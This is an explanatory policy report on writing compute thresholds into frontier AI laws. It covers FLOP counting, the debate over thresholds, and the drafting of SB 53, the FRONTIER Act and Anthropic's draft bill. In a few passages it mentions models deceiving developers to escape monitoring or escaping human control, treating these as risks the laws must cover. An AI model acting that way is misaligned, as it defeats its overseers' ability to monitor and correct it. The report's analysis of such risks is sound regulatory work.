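# Writing compute thresholds into domestic legislation on frontier AI

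## What training compute is and why laws use it

A compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to an AI model, or to its developer, once training the model has taken more than a stated amount of calculation. Legislators use such thresholds in laws on frontier models, as statutes usually call the most capable general-purpose AI models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These laws have to separate a small number of very large models from the many smaller ones, in words that a developer's lawyers can apply. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 contained the first such threshold, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, but the European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have one of 10^26.

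Compute thresholds come from compute governance, the study of how governments can oversee AI through the computing power it needs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) gave four reasons why computing power is suited to oversight. Large data centres are hard to hide, their owners can deny access to them, anyone with the records can count the chips and calculations, and few companies make the most advanced chips. A statutory threshold depends mostly on the ability to count chips and calculations.

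### Counting the operations

An AI model consists largely of numerical values called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how wrong the output is and adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation.

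FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second. FLOP is an amount of work, while FLOP per second is the speed of a chip. Pistillo and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, liken compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second is then the reading on the speedometer. A drafter who mixed up the units would end up regulating the ownership of fast computers instead of the training of large models. (Executive Order 14110 did both, with a separate reporting rule for computing clusters above a certain speed.)

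*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy roughly 10,000 chips for a year. Real runs need more chips or more time, because no chip works at its rated peak throughout. Engineers correct for this with a utilisation figure, the average share of peak speed that the chips reached. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, follows the guidelines under the EU AI Act and calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation figure.

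Because statutory thresholds are written as powers of ten, the gap between them is easy to underestimate. The number 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a standard laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10^27 operations, which implies three million years for 10^26 and 300,000 for 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price for chips and leaving out salaries and experiments. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 4×10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 at 3×10^23 and GPT-4 at 2×10^25, with each model using about 70 times as much as the one before.

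A developer can also work out the figure from the design of the model, with no data on chips at all. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the computer works backwards through the model to find out how the parameter should change. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, the sum is

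C = 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

Such a model is well above the EU's threshold but well below California's. Doubling both its parameters and its training data would bring its training compute to 9.6×10^25 operations, still just short of California's threshold of 10^26.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, estimated from parameter count and dataset size that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8×10^25 FLOP. Many developers publish neither figure, so Epoch often has to infer compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer can therefore tell where its own model falls relative to a threshold far more accurately than an outsider can.

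### From compute to capability to risk

Compute matters to legislators because of scaling laws, which are regularities researchers have found between the compute used to train a model and its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the truth. Loss falls regularly as compute grows, though the gains are small and expensive. According to Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end*, the scaling law that OpenAI found in 2020 gives about 11% lower loss for ten times the compute. A hundred times the compute would lower loss by about 21%.

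People care, though, about whether a model can write working software or help someone break into a network, and these abilities follow compute less smoothly than loss does. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of arithmetic in GPT-3. Early versions scored close to zero, and the ability then seemed to appear suddenly at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute the suddenness to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. The relation between compute and ability is steadier when averaged over many questions and models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the 6ND formula to estimate compute for 809 language models and compared it with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which would take a model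 from 50% of questions right to about 69%.

The link between capability and risk is even weaker. Heim and Koessler argue that a more capable model can do more damage if misused, and that people will rely on it for more, so its failures will do more harm. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse AI, whether it helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

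### The case for a crude proxy

The research case for using it anyway is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler and Pistillo and colleagues make it in much the same terms.

Training compute is a single number that means the same thing whatever chips a developer uses. Scores on capability tests go out of date, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a known test. Developers have less incentive to get around a compute threshold by using less compute, because with a given training method that yields a weaker model.

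Developers also know a model's training compute in advance, whereas they can't test its capabilities until the model exists. A large run uses tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so companies plan it closely, and the 6ND formula needs only the planned sizes of the model and dataset. A developer can therefore tell before training starts whether the law will apply, and can take steps such as tightening security against theft of the model during the run.

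Outsiders can also check training compute, at least in principle, because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour. Those records would show how much computing a developer used without revealing the model's design or training data. Compute is harder to verify for companies such as Google, Meta and xAI, which train models in their own data centres, because a regulator would have to inspect their internal records.

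Finally, a high threshold applies to few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that the burden would fall on a few companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year. University groups and most start-ups cannot afford to train models anywhere near the threshold. How long that stays true depends on the price of computing and where the threshold is set.

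Both papers add the condition that the threshold should work as a first filter. Pistillo and colleagues describe it as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim and Koessler argue that crossing the threshold should oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and that the results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the duties it triggers should be. A law may require a few precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

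Other fields of regulation use thresholds in a similar way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins ecological risk assessments by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and only then investigates further. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although a user count does not show whether a particular platform does harm.

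A compute threshold designed for large language models would miss some specialised models that need very little compute but can still be dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues cite MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. The size of a training run also has little to do with copyright infringement or discrimination in hiring, and Heim and Koessler would leave those to rules that apply regardless of compute.

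### Hooker's objection and the reply

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker (2024) called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluded that the thresholds governments had written were likely to fail.

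Much of the evidence concerns small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best scores from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data and better methods after the main training run, which add little to the FLOP count. She adds that scaling laws have reliably predicted only loss, so nobody can say at what level of compute a dangerous ability will appear, and that neither the US order nor the EU Act justified its choice of threshold. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers, argues that compute does not equal capability and capability does not equal risk. A threshold treats two models trained with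 the same compute alike, even if only one has had safety training.

The comparisons between models are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because they rank models by parameters and ignore training tokens, the other quantity in 6ND. A small model may have had a large training run. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10^23 FLOP, as much as training a 180-billion-parameter model on about 670 billion tokens. All four of the named models also fall below 10^25 FLOP, so their rankings are only indirect evidence about models near the statutory thresholds.

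Heim and Koessler answered Hooker directly in the August 2024 version of their paper. They conceded that compute is a poor measure of risk but argued that a threshold can still work, because it only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, which is when their risk is measured. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the reference point, argued similarly that although smaller models sometimes outperform larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first.

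This reply works well for a harmless model above the threshold, because its developer files a notice, runs the tests and has little more to do. It is less convincing for a dangerous model below the threshold, which never gets the closer look. Heim and Koessler say other regulation could address part of that problem, and they would add further measures if compute became a worse guide to risk.

### What has changed since 2024

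Later evidence has both supported and weakened these two positions from 2024. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Away from the frontier, some developers got far more out of the same compute than others. These findings fit both Heim and Koessler's use of compute to find the leading models and Hooker's point that efficient small models can do what once took large ones. But the data stop in March 2025, and the 6ND estimate leaves out most of what developers do after the main training run.

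Hooker's complaint that no model in use met the US threshold is out of date. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3 used 4.6×10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is above that threshold, and by mid-2025 it had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

The larger change is that developers now put much more compute into post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the first large run, because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute and, with one small exception, no more than about 14%. But according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training, though Epoch expected training compute to rise again with the next flagship model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*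 (2026) found that the best share of compute to give reinforcement learning rose from about 20% in a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% in one with 680 million. Frontier models are vastly larger, so these percentages may not carry over, but Heim and Koessler's reason for leaving out post-training no longer holds.

Developers and users can also spend more compute at inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that enough inference compute could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. But Ord notes that a model of GPT-4's generation might make little use of 100,000 times the usual inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing threshold regimes and found none that attached an obligation to inference.

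Researchers disagree about whether laws should use compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) identifies three positions in the literature: supporting the thresholds if governments implement them well, avoiding them, and using them only alongside measures more closely tied to risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), commissioned by the state's governor, takes the third position and advises against using training compute alone. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which uses compute as the only numerical test in its definition of a frontier model.

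## Why legislative staff need prepared text, and who supplies it

California's working group gave legislators principles, but a statute needs wording that a court can apply. In Congress, an aide usually settles with the member what the bill should do, and a lawyer in the non-partisan House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel then drafts the legal text. Neither is likely to know how a developer records a training run.

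They also have little time to find out. A House member may employ at most 18 permanent staff, who run the district offices and answer constituents as well as work on bills, so the aide who handles AI often covers several other subjects. In 1995 Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which used to explain such matters to members. Some members have technical training themselves. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and the lead sponsor of the main federal bills on frontier AI, has a master's degree in artificial intelligence.

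Capacity varies far more among the states. New Hampshire pays each of its 424 legislators $100 a year, and the Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every two years. California has a full-time legislature with specialist committee staff. In its bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection went through the bill clause by clause, compared it with the vetoed SB 1047 and the working group's report, and proposed amendments on revenue, audits and incident reporting.

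Legislators without that support often introduce model bills, which outside groups write for them. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied the model bills of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses. He found that legislators relied on these bills most when they lacked the time and staff to write their own, especially if they already sympathised with business.

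### What a clause has to settle

A research paper that recommends a compute threshold doesn't fill this gap. Heim and Koessler give a legislator good reasons for using training compute, but an aide who forwards their paper to legislative counsel with the instruction "add a compute threshold" has left most of the clause undecided. It still has to settle:

- the unit, which should be operations and not operations per second, and whether integer arithmetic counts as well as floating-point;
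- the number, and whether a model exactly on the line is covered;
- the kind of model, so that the law doesn't catch a large weather model by accident;
- which training counts, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and work done on someone else's model;
- who the developer is, and whether its parent company and subsidiaries count with it;
- when the duty begins, for example at the start of training or at release;
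- whether a capability, revenue or spending test applies as well;
- who can change any of this, and by what procedure.

Counsel will ask about some of these points. If nobody has an answer, the easiest course is to copy the wording of an existing law, which also means adopting its drafters' choices.

Specialists also make mistakes on these points. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains FLOPs as "floating-point operations per second", although compute thresholds count total operations.

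The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General redefine which developers the law covered, after considering whether a developer could tell before training that the law would apply, how complicated the test was, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. These criteria are useful to anyone drafting a compute threshold, but a recommendation has to be written out as a definition before it can be checked against them.

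### Who has supplied text

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a complete model act for Congress in 2024, though Congress never passed it. The act defined terms such as "high-compute AI developer" and "major AI hardware cluster", and it would have created an Administrator to enforce the rules. A critic argued that details such as 10^26 belonged in regulations, because a number written into a statute might at first catch models nobody meant to cover and later, as training methods improved, miss dangerous ones. The group's staff replied that page 12 of the act let the Administrator change any of the technical thresholds by rule. The exchange shows one advantage of full text over a recommendation, since readers can settle a dispute about what it says by checking the wording.

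SB 53 came from Senator Scott Wiener, working with three advocacy groups that sponsored it: Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that proposes or promotes it, and the legislator who carries it is called its author. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and several trade associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it.

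Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, wrote the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute that opens by warning against a patchwork of state rules and would stop states from regulating AI developers on several subjects for three years. A developer would have to publish a safety framework if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous 36 months, and a separate duty depends on user numbers. The draft has no compute threshold. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, published in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argues against using compute because start-ups, universities and Chinese companies with few chips are always looking for ways to train with less, and large companies would have a motive to do the same to avoid scrutiny.

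Ball's draft and the July 2025 version of SB 53 differ on the states and on compute, but they share most of their definitions and treat the risks in nearly identical terms. Both set the threshold for catastrophe at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property", and both list almost the same dangerous capabilities.

AI developers also began supplying proposals. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that it appeared a day after a White House executive order on AI security and in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, followed with its own framework. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations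 if their developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The choice of 10^25 is disputed.

Anthropic then turned its framework into a bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the story that Politico broke on 16 October, after obtaining the confidential text. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Politico noted that the language mirrored California's AI laws, including SB 53.

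According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in December that some congressional offices had asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach. The team was supposed to supply legislative concepts but wrote a complete document instead, which Amodei had not read. This is the company's own account, but it fits with congressional offices wanting a clause and having nobody to write it.

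### How SB 53's wording spread

California's SB 53 took the wording of its compute threshold from Executive Order 14110, which applied to models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with different definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after California had enacted SB 53, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's text closely. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026 on the same pattern.

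Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft largely shares the states' definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a catastrophic risk. It also imposes the same main duties, which are to publish a safety framework, produce a report for each new model, and notify the government when something goes seriously wrong.

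A shared definition makes compliance simpler and is easier to agree on, which explains this spread better than Hertel-Fernandez's finding does. A developer can calculate one number for each model and know at once whether the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois apply. Hertel-Fernandez's finding fits less well because all three states have full-time or nearly full-time legislatures, which could have written their own definitions, and New York did.

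The benefit is smaller once a developer is covered, because the states' duties still differ, and a company that complies with California's law could still break Illinois's. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Illinois also requires an independent audit, and both New York and Illinois require large developers to keep ownership and business information on file with the state.

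Legislatures that copy a text also copy any bad choices in it. Hooker complained in 2024 that nobody had justified the number in the executive order. Three states have since adopted it and two federal texts have proposed it. If 10^26 turns out to be wrong, or the method of counting has a loophole, a developer could use the same gap in every state that adopted it, and each legislature would have to close it separately. If only one did, the states would no longer share a single threshold.

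Copying can also introduce new mistakes, because drafters adjust the words to fit the rest of their bill. SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the Great American AI Act, has "other substantial modification" instead, probably because it uses "material modification" for changes to a developer's safety framework. But the bill also defines "substantial modification", as a significant change in how a *frontier model* is *deployed*. Read literally, the definition of a frontier model now depends on a term that applies only to frontier models, and a sentence about training refers to changes in deployment. The bill names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the problem may be limited to other kinds of later training, but a developer just above the threshold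 could still dispute whether its model is covered.

The bill has two simpler drafting errors. Its definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)" of a section whose definitions are numbered, not lettered; the drafters evidently meant paragraph 12, since *l* is the twelfth letter. Its definition of an affiliate covers only a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, *through an intermediary*. Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. Ball's draft avoids this with the words "directly or indirectly". A court might well interpret the bill as intended despite these errors, and a committee can correct them quickly. They matter more if another legislature copies the text first.

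### The two federal texts

The Great American AI Act took months to negotiate. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had long been looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, and Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. The bill is 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, and has titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier AI.

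In July the sponsors took out the frontier provisions and introduced them separately (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The threshold stayed at 10^26, but almost all the provisions around it changed.

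| | Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (as introduced, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Frontier developer | Must have revenue above $50 million | No revenue test |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
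| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm need not come from a single incident | Harm must come from a single incident |
| Outside review | Licensed organisations audit large developers every six months | Third parties audit large developers yearly; licensed organisations assess very large ones |
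| Changing the definitions | A federal official makes yearly recommendations from 2028 | An official at the Commerce Department may raise the thresholds |

The new tiers would change which companies face the heavier duties. A developer that has trained a frontier model, earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years is a large frontier developer under the June draft, but its spending is too low for it to be one under the July bill. A start-up that has earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion over the same three years is a large frontier developer under the July bill but not under the June draft. The July test uses the same $1 billion and 36 months as Ball's, but it adds a revenue condition and keeps the compute threshold that Ball left out.

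Some other changes bring the federal text closer to the states'. The June draft dropped the requirement that the harm come from a single incident, so smaller, unrelated harms could arguably have added up to a catastrophe. It also left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The FRONTIER Act restores both, but counts deception as a critical safety incident only when it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

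### Why preemption depends on the definitions

Both federal texts would also preempt state law, stopping states from enforcing certain laws of their own. Preemption is the most contested part of federal AI legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Great American AI Act proposed a much narrower three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI systems, and laws of general application would remain in force.

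Even this version met resistance. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts. Whether the bill does so depends largely on whether its duties and its preemption clause have the same scope. In the June draft they don't. The federal duties apply only to models above 10^26 operations whose developers have more than $50 million in revenue, while the preemption clause applies to state laws on the development of any AI model.

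Two kinds of developer would fall into the gap. The first has trained a model with 5×10^25 operations. It would have no frontier duties under the federal law, and for three years no state could impose any that specifically concerned development. The second has trained a model above the threshold but has hardly any revenue yet. A well-funded start-up could well be in this position, since Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of such a run at about $70 million. SB 53's basic duties apply to such a company today, because the state laws use revenue only to identify *large* developers. The June draft would have removed those duties without imposing any federal ones. The FRONTIER Act closes the gap for the second kind of developer by removing the revenue condition for ordinary frontier developers.

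The line between development and use is also hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum expects a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive the June draft, but a law requiring changes to a model's training or testing before release might not. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would be most at risk.

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the FRONTIER Act would preempt those three laws and others that seek to govern frontier AI, while leaving child safety and some other subjects to the states. This ties preemption more closely to the subject of the bill, but it makes any change to the definition matter more. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If it raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, the federal rules would no longer cover a model trained with 3×10^26, and the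 states could regulate that model again only if the preemption clause used the same definition and changed with it. If the clause defined frontier AI separately, nobody might be able to regulate the model's development. A drafter can avoid this problem by preempting state duties only for developers that the federal duties cover at the time.

Anthropic took a similar position in its June framework, writing that Congress should preempt state law only if it enacted a rigorous federal regime, only for the functions that regime covered, and with ambiguity resolved in favour of the states. The bill it circulated in October went further and, Hashim reports, would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and Amodei later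 called it too broad. Anthropic had described a narrow clause in June but failed to write one in October, which suggests that agreeing on the principle is easier than drafting the text.

### The charge of capture

Legislators therefore depend on people with a stake in the result. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it, and writing the first draft is an obvious way to do so. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, welcomed a test that a court could enforce but warned that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet.

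There is some evidence for the charge. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice had become law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Developers can apparently delay bills as well as write them. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a Punchbowl report, says that disagreements with Anthropic put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold.

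Anthropic's own bill drew the charge most directly. Hashim calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said Anthropic's bill made him "viscerally angry".

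The usual explanation is that legislators need outside knowledge and can get it from several sides at once. Congressional offices asked Anthropic for text because the people who train frontier models know what a developer can measure. Advocacy groups also supply text, and they sponsored SB 53 over the objections of the technology trade associations. It is not always clear which rules would serve a company's interests. Newsquawk reports that in the Senate dispute, Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Anthropic's June threshold was ten times lower than the one in the state laws, so it would cover more of Anthropic's own models and more of its competitors'.

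An interested party's definitions are easier to check than the rest of its bill. Anyone can apply a definition to known models and companies and see which ones fall outside it, so a clause that exempts its own author is easy to spot. According to Politico, Anthropic's bill largely followed SB 53's language, and the criticisms Hashim reports concern evaluators, courts and preemption, not the threshold. A legislator could reasonably accept a definition from an interested party after checking it this way, while being much more careful about the enforcement provisions.

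This kind of checking requires people to see the text and know who wrote it. Hashim's article listing objections appeared three days after Politico published the Anthropic draft. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised to revise the draft. But the draft had been confidential, and the critics saw it only because somebody leaked it. By contrast, the California committee's analysis of SB 53 names the bill's sponsors and opponents on the second page.

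## Structuring the definition

SB 53 sets its compute threshold in one sentence, which imposes no duties. The duties come in later sections and depend on the number through a series of defined terms. A drafter therefore has to decide how the number combines with other tests, and which duties depend on the result. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, says non-lawyers often misread statutes because they give each word its ordinary meaning, when many words stand for longer phrases in a definitions section.

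### SB 53's chain of terms

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its full text, listed in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four main terms, each of which adds a condition to the one before.

| Term | Added condition | Duties |
|---|---|---|
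| Foundation model | An AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks | None |
| Frontier model | Training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | None directly, but the developer's duties concern these models |
| Frontier developer | Has trained a frontier model, or has begun to and intends to use that much compute | Publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, and make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
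| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments in the reports, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

The three conditions for a foundation model exclude large specialised models. SB 53 would not cover a weather model trained with 2×10^26 operations, because it was not designed for general output. The conditions contain no numbers, so a developer might argue that computer code alone is not a "broad data set". This vagueness does little harm at this scale, since almost everyone who trains a model with 10^26 operations wants it to be general.

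The Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with enough compute, so strictly speaking no frontier model exists until the training run has passed the threshold. The definition of a frontier developer also includes anyone who has started training and "intends to use" that much compute, so the Act can apply to a developer during the run.

The chain also affects terms that seem unrelated to compute. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident" must involve a frontier model. If a model trained with 9×10^25 operations escaped its developer's control and someone died, the event would not be a critical safety incident under the Act, and the state would only encourage the developer to report it. The legislature knew of this gap and found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further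 legislation.

Raising the threshold would reduce both the number of developers the law covers and the number of accidents reported to the state. A drafter who wanted to separate these effects could define a critical safety incident in terms of foundation models and leave the publication duties tied to frontier models.

### What else a definition can test

*Legal Considerations* divides the possible elements of a definition into five kinds. The first is technical inputs, such as training compute, the number of parameters, and the size and type of the training data. The others are the model's capabilities, the risks it poses, how well regulators already understand similar models, and the context in which people use it.

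Technical inputs are easier to measure than capabilities, and capabilities are easier to measure than risk. But inputs are also the furthest from what legislators care about, and according to the paper, a definition based on a proxy for a proxy easily stops serving its purpose. Parameter count and dataset size could serve as backup measures, but they add little to a compute threshold because the 6ND formula for compute already combines them.

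The fourth kind, which the paper calls an epistemic element, separates familiar models from unfamiliar ones. The US Toxic Substances Control Act does this for chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list is legally new and needs permission. An AI law on this pattern would release a model from the frontier category once regulators understood it and others like it. But someone would have to decide when that had happened, or the law would need a proxy for unfamiliarity.

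For a time, a threshold of 10^26 operations was such a proxy. According to *Legal Considerations*, when governments first adopted it, the most capable models had used 5×10^25 operations or fewer, so the capabilities of any model above the threshold would have been unknown. It stopped being a useful proxy once developers had released several models above it.

Regulators can rarely learn enough from the context of use alone, but it can indicate how far a harm would spread. The EU AI Act considers how many users a model has and presumes a high impact on the market once the developer has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users.

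### Necessary and sufficient thresholds

A compute threshold is necessary if the law covers no model below it, and sufficient if the law covers every model above it. A threshold can be necessary, sufficient, both or neither, and this varies across the main texts.

Executive Order 14110 contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". The broad one (Federal Register, 2023) covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed, or could perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards to the version it sold.

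No company could apply that test with confidence, so the order told the Department of Commerce to write technical conditions. Until the department did so, the order required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and, apart from a separate rule for biology, on no others. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations that was good at designing weapons would have met the broad definition but didn't have to be reported, while a harmless model trained with 2×10^26 operations required a full report.

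A test this blunt is easiest to defend when it triggers only a light duty. The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, security and safety test results, which is close to what Heim and Koessler thought a compute threshold could justify. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

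SB 53's definition requires a model to meet the compute threshold and to be a foundation model. The second condition makes no difference for large language models.

The EU AI Act, which is in force, uses its compute threshold as evidence of a model's capabilities. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is regulated as a model "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act's preamble, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Compute appears only in the next paragraph of Article 51, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations.

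A model below 10^25 can therefore still come under the heavier rules. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that smaller models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out longer tasks). The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

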